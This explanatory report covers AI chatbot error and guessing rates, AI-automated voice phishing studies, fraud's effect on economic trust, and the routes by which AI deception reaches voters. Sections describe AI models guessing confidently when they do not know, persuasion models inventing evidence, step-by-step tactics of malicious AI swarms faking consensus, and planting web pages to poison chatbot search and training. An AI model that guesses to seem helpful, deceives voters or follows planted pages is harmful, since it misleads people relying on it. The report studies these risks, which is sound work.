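In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* imply a rate of very roughly 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, which gives the most correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, gives the second most, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

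Readers can also use the published scores to calculate what share of the answers a model gives are wrong, which matters more to users. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the missing percentages can be worked out from the published scores. The results are approximate because the published scores are rounded, and they leave out partly correct answers.

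| Model | Guessing rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79% | 12% | 13% |

Fable guesses at least as readily as Opus when it lacks the right answer, but it misleads less often because it has the right answer more often. Argon has the right answer least often of the four models and misleads the least. A user who can check answers might prefer Fable because it gives the most correct ones, but one who cannot would be safer with Argon, even though it fails to give a full answer to about half the questions. A low guessing rate isn't enough to recommend a model, since one that refused every question would score 0%.

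Companies can reduce guessing considerably. When the test first appeared in November 2025, GPT-5's guessing rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on an older version of the test had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. But progress isn't steady. On the current version, Google's rate rose from 4% with Gemini 4 Argon to 11% with Gemini 4 Carbon.

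The test's questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, and many chatbots can search the web, so their everyday error rates should be lower. But the test tells models to answer only when they are confident, and ordinary users rarely give that instruction. The pensioner's question resembles the test's in that a chatbot may well not know the answer unless it looks it up, since few documents outside her county describe its tax discount for the over-seventies. If it doesn't look it up, her risk depends mostly on the guessing rate, and she could not tell a guess from an answer the chatbot knew.

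## Automated fraud and its effect on economic trust

A misleading answer about the water plant would cost the pensioner a few thousand dollars at most, but the caller who says a thief is emptying her account could take all her savings. Until recently, such a call needed a person, who could talk to only one victim at a time. AI systems can now hold the conversation in a lifelike voice, which makes fraud cheaper to attempt. Cheap fraud can also harm people who never lose money to it, if they stop trusting honest callers and sellers.

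### How people respond to AI callers

Voice phishing is calling people under a false identity to obtain money or private information. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested voice phishing on 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording of one call, or read a transcript, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers made the calls with six AI voice systems and recorded human callers for comparison. The five scams involved a MasterCard account, a Gmail account, a donation, a story about the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress.

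On average, 16.5% of participants would or might have complied with the AI scams. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for the scam that used an AI-cloned voice to impersonate a sister in distress. The odds of compliance with that scam were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard call, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the latter. The voice was presumably not that of the participant's own sister, so a fraudster who cloned the right voice might do better. But the rate for a human caller asking for a donation was 32.6%, so a good story can work almost as well without AI.

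People's ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than any other measure, whether or not they thought they were listening to a machine. This finding has limited value because someone who is about to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive. Still, it suggests that recognising an AI voice gives little protection by itself.

These rates measure stated willingness, and nobody in the experiment lost money. Heiding and colleagues counted "unsure" as well as "yes", and many unsure people would hang up or ring a relative before paying. But a real caller, unlike a recording, can answer a listener's doubts and keep her on the line. The 16.5% figure is therefore useful for comparing scams and voices, but it is a poor estimate of how many people would pay.

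In an earlier trial, some of the same researchers emailed 101 people and recorded who clicked on the link (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*). Human experts and a fully automated AI system each got 54% of their recipients to click, compared with 12% in a control group. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates for the experts and the AI could differ by 20 points or more. In an experiment by Reuters and Harvard University, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written scam emails. Clicks are better evidence of potential losses than survey answers are, but a fraudster still has to get a password or a payment after the click.

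### What an automated call costs

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether such calls would be profitable. According to their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, calls made by a human at American wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the AI systems, from Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs, would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, while the other three would lose money.

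A fraudster would first have to build the system, which the researchers assume would take an engineer 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. Recovering that would take 226 days of continuous calling with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame. The ElevenLabs figure works out at $2.97 an hour ($16,120 / (226 × 24)), so the calculation assumes a single phone line in use day and night. A computer can run many lines at once, and with 100 lines the fraudster would recover the cost in a little over two days if enough people answered the phone, so the development cost hardly matters for a large criminal group.

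The hourly profit is a more serious uncertainty. It is $1 to $3, so a modest drop in the success rate could turn it into a loss, and people may be less willing to pay a real caller than they say in a survey. AI voices could also become cheaper, which would raise the profit.

Another objection is that few fraudsters pay American wages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crime complaints to the bureau, describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force human trafficking victims to run investment scams. Heiding replies that in the team's earlier work on email, AI was cheaper than even scammers in lower-income countries. That is a good answer for email, but a phone call keeps a voice system running for minutes, so AI may save less on calls.

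Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger today is cheap automation and that AI callers can be dangerous without "superhuman" powers of persuasion, though they do not rule out such powers in future systems. Their results support this, since the best AI voices did about as well as people, and ordinary persuasion is enough when each attempt costs very little.

### Whether older people are easier to deceive

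Natalie Ebner, who studies fraud against older people at the University of Florida, told Think Global Health that older adults have more "truth bias" than younger ones, which makes them less suspicious of lies.

Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, found that older people recognised scam emails about as well as students did. They asked 106 students, with an average age of 20, and 108 older people, with an average age of 70, to sort scam emails from honest ones. The students recognised 74% of the scams and the older group 73%. The older group made more mistakes overall because they were too suspicious of honest emails, accepting 55% of them compared with the students' 60%.

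The older participants had signed up for online research, so they were probably more used to computers than most people their age, and few are likely to have had dementia. Everyone also knew that some of the emails were scams. In daily life the hard part is often becoming suspicious in the first place, and the study would not have shown an age difference in that.

Official figures show a much clearer pattern, mainly in how much people lose. The table gives the complaints and losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. The last column is the average loss per complaint, including complaints from people who lost nothing.

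| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20 to 29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30 to 39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40 to 49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50 to 59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of the population, but they reported 37% of all the money lost.

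The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, collects separate fraud reports. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives its latest figures. People aged 60 and over filed 469,597 reports for 2025. About 123,000 of these mentioned a loss, and the losses totaled $3.0 billion, five times as much as in 2020. The true total is very uncertain because only 46% of fraud reports gave an age and most victims never report. The FTC's estimates for older adults therefore range from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

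The FTC's data do not suggest that older people are deceived more often. According to Fletcher (2025) in *FTC Data Insights*, adults under 60 were more likely than older adults to report losing money in 2024. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* gives an extreme case from the 2025 data for Illinois, where 41.5% of people aged 19 or under who filed a report had lost money, compared with 16.0% of those aged 80 or over. However, this comparison makes older people look harder to deceive than they are. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that older people are more likely to report failed attempts, which lowers the share of their reports that involve a loss.

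Other data suggest the opposite. Among people who reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau in 2025, those aged 65 or over were the most likely to have lost money (BBB, 2026). In a survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, 41% of those aged 50 or over had at some time lost money or sensitive information to fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. But older people have had more years in which to be defrauded, so the six-point gap is not evidence that they are easier to deceive.

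It is unclear whether the chance of being deceived rises with age, but the size of the loss clearly does. People in their twenties reported a median loss of $305 to the FTC for 2025, according to *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025*. For people aged 80 and over, the median was $2,000. If a scam worked on 10% of young targets and took $305 from each, the average loss per attempt would be $30.50. If it worked on only 5% of the oldest targets but took $2,000 from each, the average would be $100. The oldest group would then lose over three times as much per attempt, despite being deceived half as often.

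The most obvious reason older people lose so much to fraud is that they have more to take. Novak notes that Americans between 62 and 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth. In the FTC's data, only 6% of older people's loss reports involved more than $100,000, but these made up 70% of the money lost. About 7,400 people lost roughly $285,000 each, often too late in life to earn it back.

Age also affects which scams people fall for. Older adults were 324% more likely than younger ones to report losing money to a fake technical-support call, and 48% more likely to report losing it to a romance scam. Fletcher found that younger adults were much more likely to report losses from online shopping, job and investment scams. The pensioner's age is therefore a better predictor of which scam she might fall for, and how much she would lose, than of whether she can spot a lie.

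### How much fraud is known to involve AI

AI accounts for a small share of the fraud that victims report. The FBI received about a million complaints for 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. These involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints mentioning AI made up 1.6% of the total and 4.5% of losses. Older people's reported losses rose by 59% in a year, but the FBI did not record AI in their complaints before 2025, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the rise was due to AI.

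The true share is probably higher. The FBI says that many victims do not realise that AI was involved, and someone who mistakes a cloned voice for her sister's will not mention AI in her complaint. Some complaints may mention AI when none was used, for instance if a fraudster only pretended to have an AI trading program. The FTC's report on older adults contains no data on AI scams.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) scaled up the FBI's figures to account for unreported crime. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to fraud that used AI. AI's share is still about 4%, but the estimate is not independent evidence of that share because it is based on the FBI's figures. Think Global Health cites a far higher figure, that 82% of phishing emails use AI. Even if that is correct, most phishing emails fail, so AI's share of attempts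 can be much larger than its share of losses.

Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. According to the FBI, the criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and to fake endorsements by celebrities and company heads. Calls from relatives in distress, the most successful scam in the voice experiment, accounted for only about $5 million. One reason may be that many victims of these calls did not notice the AI. Another may be that fraudsters prefer investment scams because they bring in so much money per victim, with an average loss of about $145,000 in the AI-related complaints.

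### How fraud drives out honest trade

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how dishonest sellers can ruin a market for honest ones. His main example was used cars, where sellers know a car's faults and buyers do not. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they stop selling, only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money buyers lose.

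Fraudulent calls and emails can lead people to refuse honest offers too. Suppose a buyer gains 100 from accepting an honest offer and loses 200 from accepting a fraudulent one. If a share h of the offers is honest, she gains 100h − 200(1 − h) on average by accepting one, which is positive only if h is more than two thirds. With 80 honest and 20 fraudulent offers, the average is +40, so she should accept. If cheap automation raises the number of fraudulent offers to 60, the average falls to about −29. A buyer who cannot tell the offers apart will then refuse all 140, including the 80 honest ones.

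Refusing every offer protects her from fraud, so the official losses would fall. But she gained 4,000 from the first hundred offers (80 × 100 − 20 × 200) and now gains nothing, and 80 honest sellers have lost a customer. This harm does not appear in the FBI's and FTC's figures because they count money that victims report losing.

Buyers who can check an offer are much better off. If checks are always accurate, checking an offer from the worse mix is worth 100 × 80/140, or about 57, before the cost of the check. A buyer who can check for 10 keeps trading, while one who would have to spend 60 gives up. People who are less able to investigate therefore lose access to honest offers first, even if they are never defrauded.

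Most people fall between these cases, because they can tell honest messages from fraudulent ones to some extent. Alberts and colleagues also tried to teach this skill. One group learned common signs of a scam, such as misspellings, urgency and a wrong sender's address, and practised finding them. Afterwards the group recognised 81% of scam emails, up from 70%, but accepted 46% of honest ones, down from 59%. The training made people more suspicious of all emails but no better at telling honest ones from scams.

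Whether such suspicion helps depends on how common fraud is. The table shows the average value per offer if buyers in the example judged offers as accurately as this group judged emails. For instance, before training, a buyer would accept 47.2 of the 80 honest offers and 6 of the 20 fraudulent ones, so the average value per offer would be (4,720 − 1,200) / 100, or about 35.

| Offers | Accepting everything | Judging as before training | Judging as after training |
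|---|---|---|---|
| 80 honest, 20 fraudulent | +40 | +35 | +29 |
| 80 honest, 60 fraudulent | −29 | +8 | +10 |

When fraud is common, even a weak ability to judge offers keeps some trade going, and the extra suspicion is slightly useful, but when most offers are honest, the suspicion costs buyers more than it saves them. These results depend on the invented values of 100 and 200. If a fraud could take someone's life savings, suspicion would be worthwhile even when fraud is rare. The training may also help less against AI-written scams, because language models rarely misspell words.

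Honest sellers can stand out through what Akerlof calls guarantees and brand names, which give a seller something to lose. But a fraudster who pretends to be a bank exploits the bank's good name, and the better the bank's reputation, the more useful its name is to him. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to such impersonation in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026).

People are already suspicious of some honest callers. In the voice experiment, they recognized human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. Being asked whether a voice was AI probably made them more suspicious than usual, and mistaking a person for a machine doesn't mean refusing to deal with them. Still, a real bank employee who calls to warn the pensioner of a theft may have trouble convincing her. People can disbelieve genuine political evidence in the same way.

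People also avoid unknown callers. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally did not answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called, although most of them would listen to a message. AI callers were not yet common, so AI cannot have started the habit, and some people may simply dislike sales calls. To measure how much AI fraud adds to this avoidance, a survey would have to follow the same people over several years and ask which calls, payments and public services they had given up, and why.

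### Trust and economic growth

If many people withdraw from honest dealings, the whole economy could suffer. *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) compared 29 market economies, using surveys that asked whether most people can be trusted. Where the share who said yes was ten percentage points higher, annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher, after allowing for differences such as initial income and schooling. *Trust and Growth* (Zak and Knack, 2001) extended the comparison to 41 countries and found that growth was nearly one percentage point higher for every additional 15 percentage points of trust.

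Zak and Knack also explain why trust might matter. In their model, people who invest their savings through someone else can spend time checking whether that person is cheating them. Checking leaves them less time to produce anything, and people who expect to be cheated invest less. On this account, fraud that makes everyone check more would slow growth even if every check succeeded.

The correlation is weak evidence that trust causes growth, though. Growth may make people more trusting, and honest courts or good schools may improve both. Knack and Keefer tried to isolate the effect of trust using other variables, including how ethnically uniform each country was, but these could affect growth in other ways. With so few countries, a handful of unusual ones can also change the result.

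It is also uncertain whether scam calls reduce the kind of trust these surveys measure. The pensioner might stop answering unknown numbers and still think most people are honest. If fraud did lower trust by three percentage points, and if the link Zak and Knack found were causal, annual growth would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, a large loss for a national economy. But neither study measured fraud, so they provide no grounds for expecting a drop of three points rather than a much smaller one.

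## The routes by which AI deception reaches voters

Many voters go to chatbots themselves with questions about an election. Others encounter AI-written claims in campaign texts, in comments from invented people, or on web pages planted for chatbots to find. Researchers have tested chatbots' election answers extensively, but much of the concern about large numbers of AI personas still rests on forecasts.

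### Voters who ask a chatbot

About half of American adults use chatbots, but few use them for election information. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they were using one to find out about that year's elections. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of this group wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% were checking something they had heard, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, and 40% had questions about registration, polling places or postal voting. This last group is about 3% of all adults, or roughly eight million people.

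In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, a much higher share than Pew found (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Pew asked only about chatbots and the 2026 elections, whereas the other survey may have included earlier elections and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Six in ten adults read those summaries, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), but about three-quarters of people aged 65 or over never use a chatbot. People the pensioner's age are therefore probably more likely to read an AI answer they did not ask for than to open a chatbot, as she did.

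Voting rules are difficult for chatbots because they differ between states, and often between counties, and change from one election to the next. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models about the rules in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% incomplete or unclear, and 12% outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

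The researchers count only the 12% as answers that could mislead people and affect their ability to vote. Their coding rules suggest 12% is too low, because the researchers classed an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have her ballot rejected. But they deliberately chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so answers about the average state would probably contain fewer errors.

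Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe a later test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. It used questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. OpenAI's model also did far better than Anthropic's in the June test, with 89% of answers accurate and complete compared with 64%. But that test used the free versions, and both companies have stronger models.

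Other tests give very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in early 2026, compared with 7–8% the previous autumn. This was partly because Google had begun to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which cannot contain a false statement. ChatGPT wrote full answers and also made no errors, but it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error.

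Much of this variation probably comes from differences between the tasks. A registration deadline appears on many websites, so a chatbot with a search tool can usually find it. Schaul and Duncan describe a harder test, in which The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to name the right congressional district 48% of the time. The pensioner's question about a local ballot measure is closer to this harder test, since few websites will have the answer.

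Most of these mistakes are errors rather than deception, because a wrong deadline serves no one's purpose. They may still harm some voters more than others. In the June test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55% when the questions were in Spanish, and DeepSeek's share fell from 64% to 40%. In the October research, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. A voter who reads only Spanish therefore gets worse answers and has fewer pages to check them against.

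Chatbots are better at rejecting well-known falsehoods. de la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on common false claims, such as those about noncitizens voting or tampering with voting machines. No model endorsed the claim in more than 4% of its English answers, although Muse Spark and Gemini gave ambiguous answers about a fifth of the time. But each question was a single message, and a real user who believes such a claim might keep arguing until the chatbot agrees.

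### Whether a search engine would be better

Without a chatbot, few voters would consult an election lawyer. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most are also unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots had since become more accurate.

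*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,858 people in Britain, in which some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This is good evidence that switching from search engines to chatbots does not in itself make people misinformed. But the experiments covered political issues on which good sources are easy to find, so the result may not extend to local issues with few good sources, such as a water plant in a town without a newspaper.

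For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

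The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but those in Microsoft's Bing usually failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first point is fair, since 30 questions about foreign propaganda cannot give an error rate for everyday searches. The second is weaker, because context can come too late in an answer to help. One Meta AI answer attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, when someone in a hurry would probably have stopped reading.

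A chatbot can do better still if its developers restrict it to good sources. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it as accurate and unbiased. Those ratings alone are weak evidence of its quality, because people in the conspiracy experiments thought equally well of a chatbot that was misleading them. But the guide's users also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than people who used their preferred sources did, which is a more useful result.

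### Campaigns that text voters

A campaign can also start the conversation with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI agents to exchange texts with voters. The campaign gives the agent approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The agent can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia whose campaign used an agent, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but said the texts helped voters feel that someone was listening.

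If the water plant's campaign did this, the pensioner would get a friendly message asking what she thought of the measure and a quick reply to whatever she wrote, but she would not see the notes the agent kept on her.

CBS News does not describe any case in which these texts deceived someone. They are a concern because models told to persuade people with many facts have made more false claims in experiments. A model that keeps to approved material should invent fewer claims. It could still palter, that is, mislead with true statements, because the campaign chooses what to approve.

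Falsehoods are also harder for outsiders to find in private texts than in advertisements, which opponents and reporters can watch. Suppose an agent holds 3,000 conversations a day and makes a serious false claim in one of every 200. It misleads about 15 people a day, but a reporter who poses as a voter in 20 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing such a claim (1 − 0.995^20). The campaign has all the transcripts, so it could find the false claims by checking them.

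It is uncertain how many voters will talk to such an agent. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to take part, but a voter who gets an unexpected text can ignore it.

### Networks of invented people

Covert operators hide that they are campaigning. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule.

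To fake a consensus, a swarm would first map a town's online groups and learn what each one believes. Its agents would join those groups and take part in everyday conversation until other members accepted them. They would then start to express the same opinion, using different words and giving different reasons, and like one another's posts. The swarm would track which versions people responded to and use those more widely. The pensioner might read that a young father wants the water plant because of lead in the pipes, and that a retired plumber thinks the old plant will fail within a year. She would have no reason to suspect that one operator had invented both people.

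This could mislead even a careful reader, because agreement between independent people is good evidence. Suppose she starts out undecided and thinks each commenter has a 60% chance of being right about whether the town needs the plant. If ten independent commenters all say yes, the odds that they are right are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If one person controls all ten accounts, their agreement supports a probability of at most 60%, and it is no evidence at all if that person would have said yes whatever the facts were.

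Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a forecast. They describe the ways swarms might harm democracy as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how social media platforms reward coordinated posting. The activity they report as already observed is more limited: deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and pro-Russian websites apparently written for AI systems to read. They do not document any election influenced by a swarm with all the features in their definition.

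Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that the best-known earlier operation, by Russia's Internet Research Agency, had a narrow reach. When the agency posted on Twitter around the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators were too slow and expensive, and that AI removes these limits. Their argument is convincing about producing posts but less so about finding an audience, since ten times as many posts may reach the same 1% of users ten times as often. AI agents that gradually join local groups might reach more people, but nobody has yet shown that they would.

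The operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 depended much more on people (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

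The comments, which most resembled a swarm, apparently reached fewer people than the articles, which real outlets had agreed to print. Readers also find it harder to doubt an article in a familiar outlet than a comment from a stranger. But a denial or a published article shows only that a claim spread, not how many people believed it. OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own services. Its reports would not include an operator who runs an open model on their own computers, and the most successful operations may still be undiscovered.

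### Pages planted for chatbots to find

A propagandist can also reach voters through a chatbot he does not control, by publishing false pages for it to read. If a developer collects the pages as training text, a later version of the model may learn the claims in them. Planting pages for the chatbot's search tool is faster, because the chatbot may find a new page within days and use it in an answer. The voter then sees the claim in the chatbot's confident wording, perhaps with a link to what looks like a local newspaper.

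Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) reports an early NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard asked them about false stories from fake local news sites set up by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, and the chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time. In 2025, NewsGuard found a similar rate for stories from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites. Schroeder and colleagues think this network was built for machines, because its sites copy the same articles across hundreds of addresses, are awkward to read and have few human visitors.

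In NewsGuard's audits, the share of false claims that chatbots repeated rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Much of this rise came from chatbots answering more often. They declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%.

Other researchers dispute that planting explains these results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots with questions about Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated it, and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers attribute the failures to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. A chatbot asked about such a subject may cite a propaganda site because it finds little else.

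The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between 5% and about a third. NewsGuard picks false claims that are already circulating, and some of its questions imitate a user trying to produce disinformation. Its figures therefore measure how chatbots answer difficult questions, and the share of everyday answers that repeat planted claims must be far lower.

The two explanations are also compatible, because planting should work best where reliable information is scarce. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools gave inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were few. In NPR's own test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Planted pages about the war in Ukraine must compete with thousands of news reports. But the council's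 minutes and a page or two from the campaign may be all that exists about the pensioner's water plant, so three invented local news sites could supply most of what a chatbot finds.

False pages can have the same effect even when nobody planted them for this purpose. Schaul and Duncan found that the errors in chatbots' voter guides often came from websites that seemed to be AI-generated. A chatbot can thus repeat another model's mistake, and a voter who clicks on the link to check the answer will find the same mistake there.

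### A slant from the model's owner

The company that owns a chatbot has more control over its answers than any outsider does. The company can change the instructions for every user at once, or train the model to favour one side.

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. If so, one person was able to alter what the chatbot told the public without orders from the company's leaders.

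Two months later, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, its owner, Elon Musk, publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, but to the left on about a third. An owner can evidently shift a chatbot's politics within days, though not very precisely.

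These changes became known because they were crude or because Musk announced them. A company that wanted to help one side could do it more quietly, for instance by having its chatbot mention a candidate's scandals slightly less often. Each answer could still be accurate, and a voter would see too few answers to notice the pattern.

A model can also acquire a slant that nobody at the company chose. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found that all 18 models they tested preferred the Democratic nominee to the Republican in simulated votes for president. The preference was stronger in models that had gone through post-training. They then had 935 American voters discuss the candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, all now long out of date. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but the Democrat's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage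 points. That equals about 18 people changing sides, so the experiment is only suggestive.

Governments can influence models indirectly, through the text they learn from. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese media, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports another study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. People in those countries already have few independent sources, and a chatbot that learned from state newspapers can do little to make up for that.

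It is not yet known whether today's leading chatbots systematically favour a party in American elections. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are collecting chatbots' election answers, which can differ from one user to another. The researchers say that it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, but that voters should not treat AI as a neutral source. If answers do vary by user, a slant will be harder to find, because a test from a researcher's new account may not show the answers a voter gets.

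## From changed opinions to harm to democracy

A chatbot that misleads the pensioner about the water plant does not harm democracy just by changing her vote. Every campaign changes some minds, and one vote rarely decides a result. The argument that AI deception threatens democracy rests on four premises:

1. Language models can move people's beliefs away from the truth.
2. These models reach enough voters to matter.
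3. The change lasts until the vote, and the other side does not cancel it.
4. What remains of it alters results, or makes voters' decisions worse.

The conspiracy experiments are good evidence for the first premise, since models allowed to invent evidence raised belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 14 points. Researchers disagree mainly about the other premises.

### How far a result could move

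A rough estimate of a model's effect on an election is the share of voters it reaches, times the change in how those voters vote, times the fraction of that change that lasts until election day. If both sides use equally persuasive models, the net effect comes only from the difference in how many voters they reach.

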